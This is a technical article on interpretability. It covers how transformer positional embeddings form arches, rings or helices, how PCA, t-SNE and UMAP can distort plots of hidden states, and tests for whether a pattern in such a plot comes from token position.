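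By these criteria, the helix that Yedidia described in GPT-2's positional embeddings is more than an arch, because the similarity between positions rises and falls repeatedly with distance. A blog post, *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model*, reports the same behaviour in a much smaller network. The inner products between that network's positional embeddings fall with distance at first and then oscillate, and the first two principal components show a helix. The earliest embeddings are longer than the rest, which would make the helix's radius shrink before it levels off. As in GPT-2, the last position lies off the curve. The post suggests that its location may matter less because no later token attends to it.

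A rotation is harder to tell from an arch in short passages. Less than half a turn is an arc, which PCA plots with its ends level and its middle bulging to one side, much like an arch. A plot has to cover enough positions for at least one full turn to show whether the vectors return to an earlier value.

### What a smooth Gram matrix proves

Song and Zhong prove a general result about smoothness that covers several of these curves. They scale the positional means to length one, assume that the scaled vectors sum to zero, and form the Gram matrix $G$. They then mirror $G$ across its right and lower edges to get a matrix $\tilde G$ with twice as many rows and columns, which avoids a false jump at the boundary. Their measure of smoothness is a difference of differences, taken along two neighbouring rows $i$ and $i-1$:

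$$[\Delta^{(1,1)}\tilde G]_{ij} = T^2\big[(\tilde G_{i,j} - \tilde G_{i,j-1}) - (\tilde G_{i-1,j} - \tilde G_{i-1,j-1})\big].$$

Applying it $m$ times gives $\Delta^{(m,m)}\tilde G$, the discrete counterpart of differentiating $m$ times with respect to each position. Let the columns of $F_{\le k}$ be the $k$ slowest cosines, whose entries are $\cos\big((s-1)(t-\tfrac12)\pi/T\big)$ for $s = 1, \dots, k$. Theorem 1 states that for every $k \le T$ and every $m$ there is a $k \times k$ matrix $B$ with

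$$\frac1T\,\big\|G - F_{\le k}B\,(F_{\le k}B)^\top\big\|_{\mathrm{op}} \;\le\; \frac{6}{(8k)^m}\,\big\|\Delta^{(m,m)}\tilde G\big\|_{\max}.$$

The operator norm on the left is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector, and the maximum norm on the right is the largest absolute entry. If the inner products change gradually from one position to the next, a few low-frequency cosines approximate the Gram matrix closely. Doubling $k$ divides the bound by $2^m$, so the approximation improves quickly for very smooth matrices.

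The published version mistakenly swaps the indices for position and frequency; the mirroring in the proof leads to the cosines given here. The constant 8 also looks too favourable, because the proof relies on the inequality $|1-e^{i\theta}| \ge 4|\theta|/\pi$, which fails at $\theta = \pi$, where the left side is 2 and the right side is 4. A smaller constant would weaken the bound but not change how fast it falls as $k$ grows.

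The measurements agree with the theorem. The paper estimates that GPT-2's positional means occupy about 11 dimensions out of 768, and Llama 2's about 9 out of 4,096. To measure frequency, it splits the Gram matrix into products of cosines and adds up the squared coefficients, or energy. In GPT-2, the three lowest frequencies, which complete at most one cycle over the 512 positions in the sample, account for 95.4 per cent of the energy, and the ten lowest account for 99.7 per cent. Most of GPT-2's curve is therefore a single broad sweep, and any tighter coil contributes little energy.

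The theorem doesn't determine the shape of the curve. An arch, a ring and a helix with a few turns can all have smooth Gram matrices, and $B$ can combine the slow cosines in any way. A straight line is also possible. Before the scaling to length one, a line through the average position $c$ has the Gram matrix $G_{st} = (s-c)(t-c)$, which is smooth and has rank one. Smoothness explains why a few components are enough, but the curve bends because its steps change direction.

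PCA can also produce cosines when the curve is not smooth in this sense, as it does for a random walk. If the walk's expected squared length reaches 1 after $T$ steps, the expected inner product of positions $s$ and $t$ is $\min(s,t)/T$. On the diagonal, the difference then equals $T^2 \times 1/T = T$, which grows with the length of the sequence and makes the bound useless.

### Why training might produce such codes

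A positional code made of sines and cosines isn't necessarily smooth. Some of the original transformer's fixed sinusoids oscillate very quickly, which gives the code's Gram matrix a sharp ridge along the diagonal. GPT-2's learned code is smoother, which Song and Zhong attribute to natural language, where much of the information for predicting a token is nearby. Smooth positional vectors make it easy for an attention head to attend to a whole neighbourhood, because a position next to a high-scoring one will also score high. This explanation seems plausible for running text. A training passage can start almost anywhere in an article, so position 500 has much the same role as position 501.

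Once a model has learned the smooth positional code, the input text hardly affects it. When Song and Zhong fed random tokens to the multilingual model BLOOM, the ten lowest frequencies still accounted for 95.6 per cent of the energy. For GPT-2 on GitHub code, the figure was 99.5 per cent. BERT reached only 70.2 per cent on the same kind of data, which is consistent with the higher frequencies in its positional means.

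They also found a task that produces a very different positional code. They trained a transformer with 4 layers and 4 heads on addition problems written as "a+b=c", with one character per token and numbers of 5 to 10 digits. It solved more than 99 per cent of new problems of these lengths, but its Gram matrix was visibly broken into blocks, and the ten lowest frequencies accounted for only about 50 per cent of the energy. A version with RoPE gave a similar result. In an addition problem, neighbouring characters can have very different roles, such as the last digit of a number and the plus sign after it.

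The comparison with GPT-2 understates the difference because the addition model has only 33 positions, against 512 in the GPT-2 measurements. If all positional vectors were at right angles to one another, with no smoothness, the ten lowest frequencies would account for $10/33$, or 30 per cent, of the energy with 33 positions, but only 2 per cent with 512. The addition model's 50 per cent is therefore only moderately above what an unordered code would give.

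GPT-2 is also far larger, which makes it a poor control. A better one is the small model that the same researchers trained on Shakespeare, also character by character. It has 6 layers and a context of 128 characters, and it reached 84 per cent even on Wikipedia text. The two small models differ in more than their data, but this score makes model size an unlikely explanation for the broken code.

Song and Zhong also suggest that the lack of smoothness limits what the addition model can learn. Its accuracy was 32.6, 8.0, 11.1 and 9.9 per cent on numbers of one, two, three and four digits. This is weak evidence, because the model was not trained on numbers this short, and that alone could explain the failure.

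The curve may have something to do with layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector before attention. If positional embeddings grew longer along a straight line, the word embedding would make up less of the rescaled vector at later positions. For example, suppose a word embedding has length 3 and is at right angles to the positional embedding. After their sum is rescaled to length one, the word part has length $3/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.95$ if the positional embedding has length 1, but only $3/\sqrt{90} \approx 0.32$ if it has length 9.

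In *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, Gibson (2025) found that the lengths of positional embeddings vary only moderately after the first 100 positions in three sizes of GPT-2. Word and positional embeddings are also nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.15, so how much a word is rescaled depends very little on its position. A path on a sphere can't be straight, and if its points must also stay a minimum distance apart, a long path has to turn repeatedly.

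This is a good reason to expect a curve, but not a helix in particular, because many other arrangements on a sphere would also keep the lengths constant. The positions could even lie along a short, nearly straight line far from the origin, because their distance from the origin would change little.

The most specific explanation for rotation concerns looking back a fixed number of tokens. Suppose that a head should attend to the token $N$ places earlier, whatever the current position $i$. On a ring, a suitable rotation in the head's weight matrix $W$ gives the positional part of the score as

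$$p_i\,W\,p_j^\top = r^2\cos\big(\omega(i-j-N)\big),$$

which peaks at $j = i-N$ for every $i$. A straight line can't do this. With $p_t = c + tv$, the score has the form $\alpha + \beta i + \gamma j + \delta ij$, which for a given $i$ is linear in $j$. Its maximum always lies at one end of the visible text, so the head could favour the first token or the current one but never the one just before it.

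That rules out the line, but an arch would also work. If the embedding contains $1$, $t$ and $t^2$, a head can compute

$$-(i-N-j)^2 = -(i-N)^2 + 2(i-N)\,j - j^2.$$

The first term is the same for all $j$, so it cancels in the softmax. The other two are products of quantities available at $i$ and $j$. So the need to look back at earlier positions explains why the position code curves, but not why it repeats.

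Circling the ring several times may help the model distinguish neighbouring positions. On a ring of radius $r$, the correct token's score exceeds its neighbour's by $r^2(1-\cos\omega)$, where $\omega$ is the angle between adjacent positions. With a single turn over 1,024 positions, this difference is about $0.00002\,r^2$, so the weights would have to be enormous to pick out one token. Eight turns make the difference about 64 times larger, but they also put positions 128 tokens apart at the same place on the ring. The curve must then drift away from the plane of the ring to separate those positions, which makes it a helix.

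A researcher at the trading firm Jane Street derived a related result about which position codes are possible. The researcher assumed that position acts on queries and keys through linear maps, that only relative distance matters, and that the maps change continuously with position. A shift by $t$ must then have the form $e^{tM}$ for some fixed matrix $M$. This form allows rotations, exponential growth or decay, polynomial terms and combinations of these. Among the maps that change with position, only rotations keep all vectors bounded in both directions. The result concerns schemes such as RoPE that engineers choose in advance. It is only an analogy for GPT-2's learned table, since training need not produce a code with the same map at every position.

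GPT-2 XL has a faint helix and most sizes of OPT have no periodic pattern, yet they also learned to predict ordinary text, which is the best evidence that rotation isn't necessary. The blog post on the two-layer model presents its rotation argument as intuition, and Gibson infers a possible benefit from measured lengths. Neither source includes an experiment that retrains a model without the supposed cause, such as layer normalisation, to see whether the curve disappears.

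## How can a projection hide meaning and turn position into clusters?

A small example shows both effects. Suppose each hidden state has only three coordinates. The first is the topic coordinate, which is +2 for tokens from cooking texts and −2 for tokens from law texts. The other two depend on token position and trace a circle of radius 4 once as position increases. Every position occurs equally often in both topics.

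The sign of a single coordinate separates the topics, but the variance along the topic axis is $2^2 = 4$, compared with $4^2/2 = 8$ along each ring axis. PCA ranks directions by variance, so a two-dimensional plot uses the two ring axes and drops the topic axis. Each cooking token then lands exactly on the law token from the same position. The plot accounts for 16/20, or 80 per cent, of the variance but contains no information about the topic.

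The third component would separate the topics perfectly, and so would a moderate change of scale. If the topics lay further out than ±2.83, their variance would exceed 8 and the topic axis would become the first component. The plot would then show the ring edge-on, as two parallel bars, one for each topic.

PCA can also obscure meaning in embeddings that contain no position information. The blog post *Visualizing BERT's context-free embeddings* plots such embeddings, the roughly 30,000 vectors in BERT's vocabulary table. The numbers form a small group at the edge of the point cloud in the PCA plot, but they form clear clusters in the t-SNE and UMAP plots, where the four-digit years also line up along a curve.

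### What a token's neighbours have in common

t-SNE and UMAP work from distances between neighbours, not from variance. In the example, a token's nearest counterpart in the other topic is the one at the same position, 4 units away. With $n$ evenly spaced positions, the next position in the same topic is

$$d_n = 8\,\sin(\pi/n)$$

away, which gives 3.06 for eight positions, exactly 4 for six and 4.70 for five. With eight positions, the next-door neighbours therefore share a token's topic. With five, the nearest neighbour shares its position and belongs to the other topic. The topics are equally far apart in both cases, and only the spacing of the positions has changed.

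Now put 20 tokens at each combination of topic and position, and add a little noise so that they form tight clumps. What t-SNE does with them depends on its main setting, the *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of close neighbours it assumes for each point. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, write t-SNE's neighbour probabilities for point $i$ as

$$P_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\|x_j-x_i\|^2/2\sigma_i^2\big)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp\!\big(-\|x_k-x_i\|^2/2\sigma_i^2\big)}$$

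t-SNE chooses the width $\sigma_i$ so that their entropy equals the base-2 logarithm of the perplexity.

At a perplexity of 10, the 19 other tokens in a clump supply enough neighbours, and tokens elsewhere get almost no weight. The plot would show 16 clumps for eight positions or 10 for five, each with a single topic and a single position. At a perplexity of 30, a clump is too small, so $\sigma_i$ has to grow until other clumps count. Ignoring the noise within clumps, the probabilities work out as follows:

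| Share of a token's neighbour probability | 8 positions | 5 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Its own clump | 89% | 90% |
| Same position, other topic | 0.7% | 6.0% |
| Each adjacent position, same topic | 5.2% | 2.1% |

With eight positions, the strongest links between clumps connect neighbouring positions on the ring within one topic, so t-SNE would tend to draw one ring for cooking and another for law. With five, the strongest links join the two topics at the same position, so t-SNE would tend to draw five groups, each half cooking and half law. These groups would correspond to positions rather than themes. Both perplexities lie within the usual range of 5 to 50.

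In UMAP's neighbour graph, if each clump has three tokens and each token has $k = 5$ links, two of a token's links stay inside its clump and three leave it. With five positions, those three links all go to the same position in the other topic, so the graph splits into five separate pieces that mix the topics. With eight positions, they all stay within the topic. Larger clumps are harder to join because UMAP makes the weights of a token's links add up to $\log_2 k$. For $k = 30$ that total is 4.9, and in a clump of 20 a token's links to its 19 close neighbours use it up, so UMAP would probably draw every clump separately.

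*UMAP Is Spectral Clustering on the Fuzzy Nearest-Neighbor Graph* (2026) derives a formula that shows why these links matter so much. If linked points lie close together in the plot, UMAP's loss is approximately

$$2a\sum_{i<j} v_{ij}\,\|y_i-y_j\|^2 + \mathcal{L}_{\text{repel}},$$

where $v_{ij}$ is the weight of the link between two tokens, $y_i$ and $y_j$ are their places in the plot, and $a$ is a constant. The first term pulls linked tokens together and the second pushes random pairs apart. The original vectors enter only through the weights. If those weights connect tokens by position, so will the clusters.

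Real hidden states vary in hundreds of dimensions, and a t-SNE plot can make weak clusters among them look strong. Bergam and colleagues prove that adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the possible t-SNE plots unchanged. Independent noise adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance. With a variance of 0.02 in each of 768 dimensions, that amount is about $2 \times 768 \times 0.02 \approx 31$. A token in the example would then be about 5.5 units from the others in its own clump and 6.8 from those at the same position in the other topic, but the clumps would look almost as distinct in the plot as before. Using measurements of 2,638 cells, the same researchers built an artificial dataset with far weaker clusters than the original, and the two t-SNE plots were practically indistinguishable. Wide gaps between positional clusters in a t-SNE plot are therefore poor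 evidence that position dominates the vectors.

### How a continuous curve breaks into pieces

With 512 positions instead of eight, the ring is practically continuous. From any point, the next position is 0.05 units away, and about 85 positions on either side are nearer than the same position in the other topic. A good neighbour-based plot would show two unbroken rings, one per topic.

The starting layout can prevent t-SNE and UMAP from showing a circle in the data as a circle. Kobak and Linderman (2021), in *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP*, sampled 7,000 points from a circle with very slight noise. When the points started in random positions, t-SNE produced a knot and UMAP a tangled web with several tears. Both methods mainly pull near neighbours together, so they can get stuck with the circle in the wrong overall arrangement. Starting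 t-SNE from a PCA plot, or UMAP from a layout computed from the neighbour graph, recovered the circle.

A projection can split a group in the same way. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* describes a UMAP plot of blood cells, again with a random start, in which one cell type appeared as two groups on opposite sides of another cluster. The paper calls the gap artificial because the two groups share many neighbours.

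Starting t-SNE from PCA is generally good advice, but if the leading components reflect position, so will the large-scale layout from which t-SNE begins. In the example, the two topics' rings would start exactly on top of each other, and t-SNE would have to separate them. Kobak and Berens (2019), in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics*, considered the objection that a chosen start might impose a false structure, and replied that a random one is more likely to do so. A PCA start does guard against arbitrary layouts, but it doesn't help if the structure it supplies is itself a positional artefact.

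Low perplexity also causes breaks. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) ran t-SNE on points along a trefoil knot, which is a closed curve. At a perplexity of 2, three of five runs broke the curve, but at 50 all five gave the same unbroken shape. A perplexity of 2 also produced conspicuous clumps from 500 points of random noise.

A higher perplexity doesn't always prevent a large break. In *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024) applied t-SNE to 1,000 points on a Swiss roll, a smooth sheet rolled into a spiral, and t-SNE split the sheet in two even at a perplexity of 150. To trace such breaks, they moved one extra point in a straight line from the centre of one group of points to the centre of another. Between 47 and 48 per cent of the way, the point's best place in the plot jumped from one cluster to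 the other, because the loss had two separate low points and a tiny movement changed which was lower. In a fixed PCA projection, a small movement of the vector always produces a small movement in the plot.

No single perplexity suits all data. Kobak and Berens recommend about 1 per cent of the sample size for large sets of cells. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) applied t-SNE to 19,029 nerve fibres from eight known bundles in the brain. At the default perplexity of 30, each bundle broke into several sub-clusters. The paper estimated that one bundle needed a perplexity of 1,331, or 7 per cent of the sample, but raising the perplexity to suit that bundle left three others poorly separated. *Dimensionality Reduction has Quantifiable Imperfections* (2018) found that perplexities of 512 and 1,024 made plots of handwritten digit images worse. Liu and colleagues suggest raising the perplexity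 until their measure of small breaks stops falling quickly, which at least bases the choice on the data.

UMAP may keep a positional curve unbroken more often than t-SNE if both start from a good initialization. Böhm, Berens and Kobak (2020), in *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings*, found that UMAP plots resemble t-SNE plots made with stronger attraction between neighbours. They also found that stronger attraction represents continuous shapes better, while stronger repulsion is better for separate clusters.

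When t-SNE breaks a curve of token positions, each piece contains a run of consecutive positions, for example tokens 1 to 90 and 91 to 240. In news articles, the first piece would include most of the headlines and opening sentences. Its words could well have something in common, so a reader looking for a theme might find a plausible one even though t-SNE cut the curve at an arbitrary point.

t-SNE can also draw a ring where none exists. Wattenberg and colleagues took two groups of 75 points in 50 dimensions with the same centre, one spread 50 times as widely as the other. At a perplexity of 50, the wide group appeared as a circle around the tight one. In a plot of hidden states, such a circle could easily pass for a positional ring.

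### The choice of layer

How far position dominates a PCA plot depends on its variance relative to everything else in the hidden states. Song and Zhong measured this in each layer with the relative norm,

$$\frac{\|P\|_{\text{op}}}{\|M\|_{\text{op}}},$$

where $M$ contains the hidden states minus their overall average and $P$ contains the corresponding positional means. The square of this ratio compares the variance along the strongest positional direction with the variance of the first principal component of all the hidden states.

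In the ring example, both variances are 8, so the relative norm is exactly 1 even though topic accounts for a fifth of the total variance. If the topics were at ±4, their variance would be 16 and the relative norm would fall to $\sqrt{8/16} \approx 0.71$. A value near 1 therefore means that position is at least as strong as any other influence on PCA's first axis, but the vectors can still contain substantial other information.

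Song and Zhong's values for GPT-2 and BERT, on web pages and on computer code, include these:

| Layer | GPT-2, web pages | GPT-2, code | BERT, web pages | BERT, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (input) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| 12 (last) | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.47 |

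For GPT-2 on web pages, a PCA plot of any layer up to the eighth is likely to show mostly position along its first axis. By layer 10, the strongest positional direction has only about 40 per cent as much variance as the leading component, and at layer 12 it has about 0.6 per cent as much. Plots of the same texts could therefore show a smooth curve at layer 6 and clusters at layer 12. The topics may already be present in layer 6 on axes that the plot leaves out, so the two plots don't establish that GPT-2 sorts tokens by topic only at the end.

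BERT has a different profile. Position is weaker at its input, peaks near 0.98 in layer 5 on web pages and remains substantial in the last layer. A layer number that gives a mostly non-positional plot in one model can't simply be carried over to another. (BLOOM and Llama 2, which add no positional vector, have much lower values in most layers.)

The ratio also depends on the kind of text. On code, GPT-2's ratio has already fallen to 0.49 at layer 8, half its value on web pages. Anyone who checks a layer on one collection of texts and then plots a different collection could therefore misjudge how much of the pattern is positional.

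Song and Zhong suggest that position fades in the last layer because that layer feeds directly into the prediction, so position is no longer needed there. This explanation fits GPT-2 better than BERT, whose last layer still scores 0.60 on web pages. A fall in the ratio could also mean either that the positional means have shrunk or that the other differences between hidden states have grown. GPT-2's vectors become much longer towards the last layer, so growth in those other differences could explain part of the fall. Plots of successive layers may hide this growth if each panel is rescaled, as Song and Zhong's were to make the spirals easier to see.

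### One extreme token

Even the ring can disappear from a PCA plot if the sample includes a first token with a very large embedding. In the version with eight positions and 20 tokens per clump (320 tokens in all), adding one token 100 units out along a fourth axis gives that axis a variance of about $100^2/321 \approx 31$. This is nearly four times the variance of a ring axis, so the fourth axis becomes the first component and the plot has room for only one ring axis. The ring then appears as a line 8 units long, with a single point far to one side. A second extreme token in a new direction would replace the remaining ring axis too, and the other 320 tokens would shrink to a dot.

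Song and Zhong leave the first token out of their measurements and plots because it receives a large share of attention, which usually distorts the plots badly. They follow earlier work that treats it as a "null token", which receives the attention a head still has to assign when no other token matches the query.

Dropping the first token also removes a real effect of position. If that token's vector is similar in every text, it adds to both $P$ and $M$, and keeping it would probably have pushed the relative norm towards 1 wherever the vector is extremely long. The values in the table therefore describe position only among the remaining tokens.

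t-SNE has the opposite problem with outliers. Bergam and colleagues prove that a t-SNE plot can't show one point extremely far from all the others, whatever the data. In their experiments, distant outliers often ended up inside ordinary clusters. Liu and colleagues saw the same when they mixed pictures of textures into a set of photographs: some of the textures landed among the deer, trucks and cars. A first token could likewise appear among ordinary words, where nobody would think of removing it.

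A point in the middle of the data can distort the plot even more. Bergam and colleagues drew points from two high-dimensional clusters, which t-SNE separated cleanly. When they added one point at the mean of the data, the clusters disappeared from the plot. In many dimensions, points can be about 1.4 times as far from one another as from the centre, so the added point becomes a near neighbour of all of them. Someone who adds the average hidden state to a t-SNE plot as a landmark could cause this by accident.

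UMAP is sensitive to long vectors if it uses ordinary distance, but not if it uses cosine distance, which depends only on direction. Even with cosine distance, the outliers that Ning and colleagues found in UMAP plots of LLaMA's vectors squeezed the other points into a smaller area in three of six runs, in one case severely.

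## How can one test whether a pattern comes from position?

The easiest test is to colour the points by token position, which is how Yeh and colleagues recognised the spirals in BERT's attention heads. If the colours follow the pattern, position is correlated with it but may not cause it. To test whether it does, one has to change the text while keeping the positions, or move the same text to other positions.

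### Measuring what the colours show

A number is harder to misread than a colour gradient. Let $y_{c,t}$ be the coordinate, on one plotted axis, of the token at position $t$ in sequence $c$. Let $\bar y_t$ be the average at position $t$ over all $C$ sequences, and $\bar y$ the overall average. The share of the axis that position explains is

$$R^2 = \frac{C\sum_t (\bar y_t - \bar y)^2}{\sum_{c,t} (y_{c,t} - \bar y)^2}.$$

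At 1, all tokens at a given position have the same coordinate, whatever the text. At 0, the averages don't differ between positions.

An ordinary regression line is a poor substitute for these averages. In an arch with $\cos x$ on the first axis and $\cos 2x$ on the second, a straight line in $x$ explains about 99 per cent of the variance on the first axis but none on the second, because the second falls and then rises by the same amount.

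But the averages also fit noise. With 20 passages of 512 tokens, a coordinate unrelated to position would still give an $R^2$ of about 5 per cent. With a single passage, $R^2$ is always 100 per cent because each average contains only one token. Grouping the positions into 20 bins lowers the 20-passage figure from 5 per cent to about 0.2 per cent, if the tokens are independent of one another.

The axes of a t-SNE or UMAP plot have no fixed meaning, so looking at each token's neighbours is more useful. For each token, one can take the ten nearest tokens from other passages and count how many have a position within five of its own. Tokens from the same passage are left out because nearby ones share a topic as well as a similar position. In passages of 512 tokens, about 2 per cent of neighbours would match by chance. Repeating the count on the original vectors also helps, because a match that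 appears only in the plot may come from the projection.

A high score on either measure does not prove that the pattern comes from position, because position and content are correlated in real text. News articles open with a headline and often the name of a city, and scientific papers end with references. A model that recognised headlines but had no other information about position would still place early tokens together. Starting each passage at a random point in a long document reduces this problem, since headlines can then occur anywhere in the passage.

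Training a classifier to predict position is a more sensitive test, but it has the same weakness. In *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020) trained a linear classifier on each layer of BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model, using sentences from film reviews. The classifiers recovered position almost perfectly from the lowest three layers and less well from the higher ones. Such a classifier can rely on directions with very little variance, which a PCA plot would leave out, so its success doesn't show that position explains the pattern in a plot.

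### A permutation test

A permutation test compares the measured $R^2$ with the values that arise when the position labels are wrong:

1. Leave out first tokens and special markers that always stand at the same position. Project the remaining tokens and choose an axis.
2. Compute $R^2$ with the true position labels.
3. Within each passage, shuffle the position labels among the tokens, independently of the other passages. The coordinates stay as they are.
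4. Compute $R^2$ again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are 999 shuffled values.
6. Count the shuffled values that are at least as high as the true one. If there are $b$ of them, the p-value is $(1+b)/1000$.

Shuffling within passages matters most when the passages differ in length. If only long essays reach position 400, shuffling across the whole collection would make the difference between essays and news items look like an effect of position.

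A complete shuffle makes the p-value too small, though. Neighbouring tokens usually have similar hidden states, partly because they belong to the same sentence or topic, and shuffling destroys this similarity. If 50 neighbouring tokens carry only as much information as 5 independent ones, the variance of their average is ten times what the shuffle implies. A better version of step 3 shifts all labels in a passage by the same random number of places and wraps them round at the end. If token 1 becomes 201, for example, token 2 becomes 202. This keeps the order of the text except for one break where the labels wrap round.

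PCA doesn't use the labels, so it doesn't need to be rerun after each shuffle. Plots of positional means are an exception, because the labels determine which tokens go into each average. For these plots, one has to redo both the averaging and the PCA after each shuffle. To test two axes at once, one can take the larger of their two $R^2$ values, both for each shuffle and for the true labels.

With thousands of passages, even an $R^2$ below 1% can be statistically significant, so the p-value means little without the $R^2$. The test also doesn't solve the problem of headlines, which occur early more often than chance would predict.

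### Destroying the content

One test is to run the model on random tokens, which have no topic, grammar or headline. If the curve still appears, the wording can't be the cause. A milder control is to shuffle the tokens of real passages, which preserves how often each word occurs. Shuffling within each passage also preserves much of its topic, but moves headline words to arbitrary places.

The runs in which Song and Zhong gave models unfamiliar input can serve as controls:

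| Model | Input | Energy in the ten lowest frequencies | Estimated dimensions of the positional means |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Computer code | 99.5% | 11.5 |
| BLOOM | Random tokens | 95.6% | 10.4 |
| Small Shakespeare model | Wikipedia text | 84.0% | 5.4 |
| BERT | Computer code | 70.2% | 12.5 |

For GPT-2, BLOOM and BERT, the estimated dimensions are almost the same as on ordinary text. The random-token result is the most informative, because code has its own positional patterns. For example, many files open with a licence notice and a list of imports.

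These percentages describe the shape of the positional curve, not its share of the variance in the hidden states, so a curve that accounts for little of the variance can score as highly as one that accounts for most of it. BLOOM's curve on random tokens may also differ from the one visible in a plot of ordinary text.

One can fit PCA to the ordinary text, project the positional means from the random-token run onto the same axes, and see whether the two curves coincide. Ning and colleagues, in their post for ICLR Blogposts, recommend reusing a fitted PCA and keeping the same axis limits when comparing experimental conditions. Fitting a new PCA to each condition would mislead because two curves in completely different directions can both appear as an arch.

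If the curve disappears on random tokens, position may still be the cause, because such input is rare in training and the model's attention may work differently on it.

### Same position, different text

One test is to plot only tokens at the same position, such as position 300, from several thousand unrelated passages. Position can't explain any differences between these points, so clusters that remain must have another cause. If position controls the axes of the original PCA plot, the points should all fall near the same place on its curve. It is sensible to repeat the test at several positions in case one is unusual.

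t-SNE needs an additional comparison. A plot of one position contains far fewer points than the original, and a change in sample size can alter the picture by itself. A random sample of the same size from all positions shows how much of the change is due to this.

This test is good at showing that a cluster doesn't come from position, but less good at showing that one does. Points from positions 50 and 400 might form two separate groups because the content of openings differs from that of later paragraphs. To rule that out, one has to compare the same words at both positions.

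### Same text, different position

One way to move a passage is to put other text in front of it. A 50-token passage could follow 100 tokens of filler in one run and 300 in another, with many different fillers of each length. Let $h_t^{(s)}$ be the hidden state of the passage's $t$-th token after $s$ tokens of filler, averaged over the fillers. The positional means predict a movement of

$$\Delta_t = \mathrm{pos}_{t+300} - \mathrm{pos}_{t+100},$$

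and the part of it that occurs is

$$\beta_t = \frac{\big(h_t^{(300)} - h_t^{(100)}\big)\cdot \Delta_t}{\|\Delta_t\|^2}.$$

A $\beta_t$ near 1 means that the token moves as far along the curve as its new position predicts, while a value near 0 means that it doesn't follow the curve. A run without filler is a poor baseline because the passage would contain the oversized first token.

Adding filler before a token changes its context as well as its position. The embedding of "stock" may move towards the broth sense after a recipe and towards the shares sense after a financial report. Averaging over unrelated fillers removes much of this effect, and comparing fillers of equal length shows how large it is. But a longer filler also gives attention more earlier tokens to average over, whatever text it contains.

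GPT-2's table of positional embeddings allows a cleaner experiment. One can keep the same passage and add rows 201 to 250 of the table instead of rows 1 to 50, which changes the positional vectors but not the text or the number of earlier tokens. It is wise to start both runs with an extra token that has its usual positional embedding, since many heads attend to the first token. This experiment is uninformative for a RoPE model, because position affects its attention scores only through differences in position, so moving every token by 200 places leaves all hidden states unchanged.

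The most drastic test is to retrain the model without positional embeddings. Luo and colleagues did this to explain a pattern in individual coordinates. In BERT, coordinate 557 had the lowest value in 96.6 per cent of 3.68 million token vectors. It was also extreme in BERT's first positional embedding, and it contributed more than the average coordinate to the predictions of a classifier trained to predict position, measured as the size of the classifier's weight times the coordinate's value. But the classifier had no constant term, and a coordinate that is always large could have served as one, so the high contribution is weak evidence that the coordinate carries information about position.

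Luo and colleagues got better evidence by training two RoBERTa models, one with positional embeddings and one without, each for about 35 hours on four GPUs. A single coordinate had the highest value in 82.6 per cent of the vectors from the model with positional embeddings, but no such coordinate appeared in the other model.

But the second model was also much worse at predicting words. Its perplexity, a measure of uncertainty, was 354, compared with 4.3 for the first. It could not use word order, so the extreme coordinate may be missing because the model learned so little about language. A fairer comparison would use a model with another positional scheme and a perplexity similar to the first model's.

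### Telling a ring from an arch

Even when a curve clearly comes from position, it may be unclear whether the positional code is periodic, since PCA can produce arches and phantom oscillations from any smooth sequence. Neuroscientists have argued about a similar question since 2012, when Churchland and colleagues reported that the activity of groups of neurons, including those in the motor cortex, rotates. *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings* re-examined their data and found that such rotations appear whenever neurons reach their peak activity in a consistent order. Multiple regression could also produce arbitrary figures, such as Lissajous curves, from the same data.

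Ordinary shuffles are not enough to test whether a pattern comes from position. *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* explains that shuffling time points preserves the data's dimensionality but not its smoothness, while shuffling experimental conditions preserves its smoothness but not its dimensionality. A rotation could therefore appear stronger in the original data than in the time-shuffled data merely because the original data is smooth.

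Elsayed and Cunningham developed a method that creates *surrogate data*. It draws random arrays that match the real data's averages and its covariances across time, neurons and stimuli, but otherwise have as little structure as possible. *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* gives the formal version. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* repeated its rotation analysis on 1,000 such arrays. If the real result lies within the range of the surrogate results, the averages and covariances are enough to explain it.

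The method doesn't carry over directly to a plot of positional means, even though hidden states also form a three-way array of sequences, positions and dimensions. The means form a single path, whose covariance across positions is essentially its Gram matrix, and the PCA plot depends only on that matrix. Surrogates that preserve the matrix would reproduce any ring in the data, so the test would almost never detect one.

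The surrogates for such a plot should preserve only the similarity of nearby positions. A simple choice is

$$K_{st} = e^{-|s-t|/\tau},$$

with $\tau$ chosen to match the real similarities at short distances. If $K = LL^\top$ and $Z$ is a $T \times k$ table of independent normal random numbers, the rows of $LZ$ form a path in $k$ dimensions with no built-in period. On a real ring, the average similarity between positions falls with distance and then recovers. One measures this recovery in the real positional means and in 999 random paths, after subtracting the mean from each. If the real recovery is larger than nearly all the others, smoothness of this kind doesn't explain it.

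The choice of $k$ matters because two unrelated vectors in $k$ dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{k}$ in magnitude. This is 0.04 in 768 dimensions but 0.30 in the 11 or so that GPT-2's positional means occupy, so surrogates with 768 independent dimensions would make chance recoveries look much rarer than they are.

A result that isn't significantly stronger than the surrogates' doesn't rule out a rotation. In the feedback-controller study, rotations in the neural recordings were significant at first, but not after the experimenters reduced the number of neurons to match their smaller set of muscle and movement signals.

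### Token length, frequency and syntax

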